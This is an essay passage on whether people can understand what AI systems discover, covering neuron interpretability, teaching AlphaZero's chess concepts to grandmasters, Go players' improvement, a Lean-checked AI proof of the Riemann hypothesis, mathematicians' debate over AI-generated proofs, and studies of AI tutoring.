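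Other researchers have found models easier to read than they expected. Many believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this mixing came from weak tools and fixable flaws in early networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but with ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent are. Cammarata presents this argument as a working hypothesis and says researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

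A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models have concise descriptions and predictable behavior. AI agents wrote the descriptions, which partly answers Byrnes's worry about the number of entries. However, one neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare second use connected with tornadoes, so a label that is right nearly all the time can still fail in an unusual situation.

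These findings are evidence against the idea that current models already use concepts foreign to us. They are weaker evidence about an AGI that has learned for centuries, because current models learned from human text and pictures and are recent enough that people already know most of what the models have learned.

Descriptions can also be convincing but false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. They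 want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions in the network, which is a partial safeguard.

Researchers could test whether neuron labels go out of date. They could label the neurons of a model trained only on science up to some date, train it further on later discoveries, and check how well the old labels still predict when each neuron is active. Some labels would fail because any further training disturbs a network, so a second copy would need the same amount of extra training on older material as a control. If labels failed more often where the new science reorganizes old concepts than where it only adds facts, the model would be going through something like conceptual change.

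## Whether people can learn what machines have found, 2023 to 2026

In *Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a short story in *Nature*, the writer Ted Chiang imagined a future in which "metahumans" do all the original science. Human scientists have either left the field or turned to interpreting what the metahumans discover. *The Evolution of Human Science* (2014), a blog post that shares the story's later title, quotes the passages about these interpreters. Some decipher translated metahuman papers, which are cryptic but presumably not entirely inaccurate. Others take metahuman devices apart, solely to learn what physical principles they depend on.

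The interpreters in Chiang's story do make progress. Experiments have recently confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. People in the story can understand at least some of what superior minds find, but they can't keep up. Chess, Go and mathematics now offer some evidence on both points.

### Lessons from chess and Go

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never studied a human game, so its ideas, unlike most of a language model's, did not come from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), searched the program for ideas that chess players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

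They defined a concept as a concise piece of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps the other play. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the internal state of AlphaZero's neural network, which one can write as a list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. To find a concept, they solved

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

on the condition that v distinguishes positions on the line of play AlphaZero chose from positions on lines it considered and rejected. Minimizing the sum pushes most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Because the method compares whole sequences of moves, it can find the reasons for a plan as well as features of a single position.

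A direction found this way might be useless to a person or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took another AI player that did not know the concept, trained it on example positions, and kept the concept only if the examples helped. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's internal states for its own games with those for human games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in the states for its own games. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games can't explain the difference.

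The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. They tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue an attack near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions than before. But if luck alone decided whether each player improved, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. They may also have improved because they got used to the type of puzzle.

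Because of the teachability filter, the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had already learned from examples, so their success doesn't show how much of the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the concepts also combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so they were only a short step beyond what a grandmaster knows. Schut and colleagues think conveying some machine knowledge may require new language, and they relied on the players' ability to generalize to avoid that problem.

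Professional Go players provide a much larger sample. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in one game astonished the commentators. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

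Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement in 749,190 professional moves. It was largest early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones. But openings are the easiest part of the game to memorize, and someone who copies a program's opening will play it better whether or not they understand it. The Go studies therefore show that people can benefit from what machines have found, but they are weaker evidence that players learned new concepts.

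### What a computer check establishes

In mathematics, people can now confirm an AI system's result without understanding it. The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, including those for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else it equals zero, the real part of s is 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers.

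On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

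The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof usually takes months. He compares the announcement to AlphaGo's 37th move.

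A computer can check that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the conclusion is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

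The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Lean's main library. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, is harder because the definitions behind the statement took up about 5,600 lines in the checked proof produced by the company Axiom. As of November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

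Even a correct proof of the right statement may not explain why the statement is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra confirms this, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A student can check both steps without seeing why adding odd numbers produces squares.

A picture answers that question. To enlarge a square of n by n dots by one row and one column, the student adds n dots along one side, n along another and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in all. Each odd number is therefore the border that turns one square into the next. The student can reuse the idea to enlarge a cube of blocks, which takes three faces, three edges and a corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks.

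The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles from June 2026, says that mathematicians value proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they provide. Alpöge's proof has so far provided only certainty. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that an intelligible proof also lets people see that a theorem is true without trusting anyone. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check has to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them.

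"Empty" is too strong, however, because people can use the result before anyone understands the proof. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these now hold without the condition.

### How well mathematicians understand the new proofs

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett quotes the remark in *After the heroes* (2026) and adds that no human has read all of the code.

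Alpöge did not release a paper in ordinary language. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said such a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the real figure was 60,000. A mathematician who read ten pages every working day would need about 24 years to read it.

That length is weak evidence of how far the ideas are from existing mathematics. Alpöge wrote that he had made the code long on purpose because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A long proof may contain one new concept and much routine calculation. Until someone separates the two, nobody can tell whether understanding the proof will take a month or many years.

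Mathematicians have begun that work. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to efforts to explain the proof's new ideas. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof. It is too early to say how long a full explanation will take.

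People have already learned from some AI results. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Adapting an idea to a new problem is much better evidence of understanding than citing it or saying it makes sense.

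A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes it as AI cracking another century-old problem. According to the conjecture, if a set of polynomials passes a certain test, other polynomials can undo what it does. Anyone can confirm an explicit counterexample by calculating that the polynomials pass the test but give the same output for two different inputs. The calculation does not explain how someone might have thought of those polynomials. That same month, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, wrote what he called a digestion of the counterexample, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites.

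The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6 are a harder test because there are so many of them. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, finds "some tremendous ideas" in the papers but calls them atrociously written. OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Only 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

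Poor writing is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who says most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. The commentator adds that a colleague asked Claude to rewrite one, on the unique games conjecture in computer science, and got a better version.

AI systems can also write acceptable proofs from the start. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test called First Proof, for which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Experts judged the answers of four publicly available AI systems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer needed no more than minor revisions. The test measured whether experts approved of the proofs, not whether readers learned from them. No one seems to have tested how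 well mathematicians understand AI-generated proofs compared with human ones.

### Problem solving as a proxy

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks. They say solving a famous problem was valuable because it reliably showed that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could go into a textbook for graduate students or even undergraduates. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time for this, and the medalists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. They also say AI could speed up real understanding.

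Tao's essay, from the month before, breaks this process into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks it.
3. Someone writes it up clearly.
4. Other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, often with a better proof than the first one.

AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao expects it to improve at the third but thinks the last two depend on people and will stay slow. If so, faster discovery will mostly add to the backlog of proofs that people have yet to absorb, a condition he calls "proof indigestion". He notes that the growth of the literature and the strain on peer reviewers had begun to cause it before modern AI.

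The fifth stage matters most for the burden of knowledge because that is usually when people simplify results, as they did with calculus. If AI adds results faster than people can rework them, students will have more separate results to learn and fewer general ideas that connect them.

People can also learn from failing to solve a problem. The British mathematician Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

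| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

He noticed that the table for nth powers always ends in a constant row, whose value is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or 6 for cubes. He found this general pattern on his own, though he did not prove Fermat's theorem. A child who asked a chatbot for the proof would have got a correct answer but might never have made the table.

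Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two objections to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they do not fully understand, and that the classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one person can absorb. He says they can treat machine proofs the same way and choose which ones are worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He also questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems without becoming good at the rest of mathematics.

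Nguyen is right that nobody has to absorb everything. Calegari writes that the October papers made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with other fields, so a student of that subject may be able to ignore nearly all of them. But selective reading works only if some people understand enough of the results to tell others which ones matter, and those people now get little credit for it. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving original explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs traditionally receive.

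### AI as a tutor

The same systems that add to the body of results could also help people understand it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that where an author now writes "the proof is left to the reader", a language model could supply the missing steps in a form that people can read and a computer can check. A student would no longer have to find an expert who remembers those steps.

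Experiments with students suggest that AI tutoring can work, but how well depends heavily on its design. At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students study one topic with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. The median gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor as in the class.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, worries that future mathematicians will also be tempted to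 get answers from AI. In the Korean article *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), he says that students who can easily get one answer lose the chance to struggle with a problem and see it in several ways.

Clearer writing may not be enough either, since simplified texts helped lay readers only a little in Google's experiment. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. Human authors usually show where they struggled, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know to slow down. An AI system may present hard steps as smoothly as routine ones, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by working through papers that frustrated him.

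AI will bring people closer to the frontier only if it speeds up learning more than it speeds up discovery. If it doubled both the speed at which students learn and the depth of knowledge in their field, they would train for as long as before. Current experiments measure only the effect on learning, and they use school and introductory university material.

The Harvard tutor's instructions also included worked solutions written by the teachers, an advantage that a tutor at the frontier would lack. Nobody has yet written a comparable explanation of the Riemann proof. Lean could check each step an AI tutor gave, but not whether the tutor had picked out the ideas that matter.
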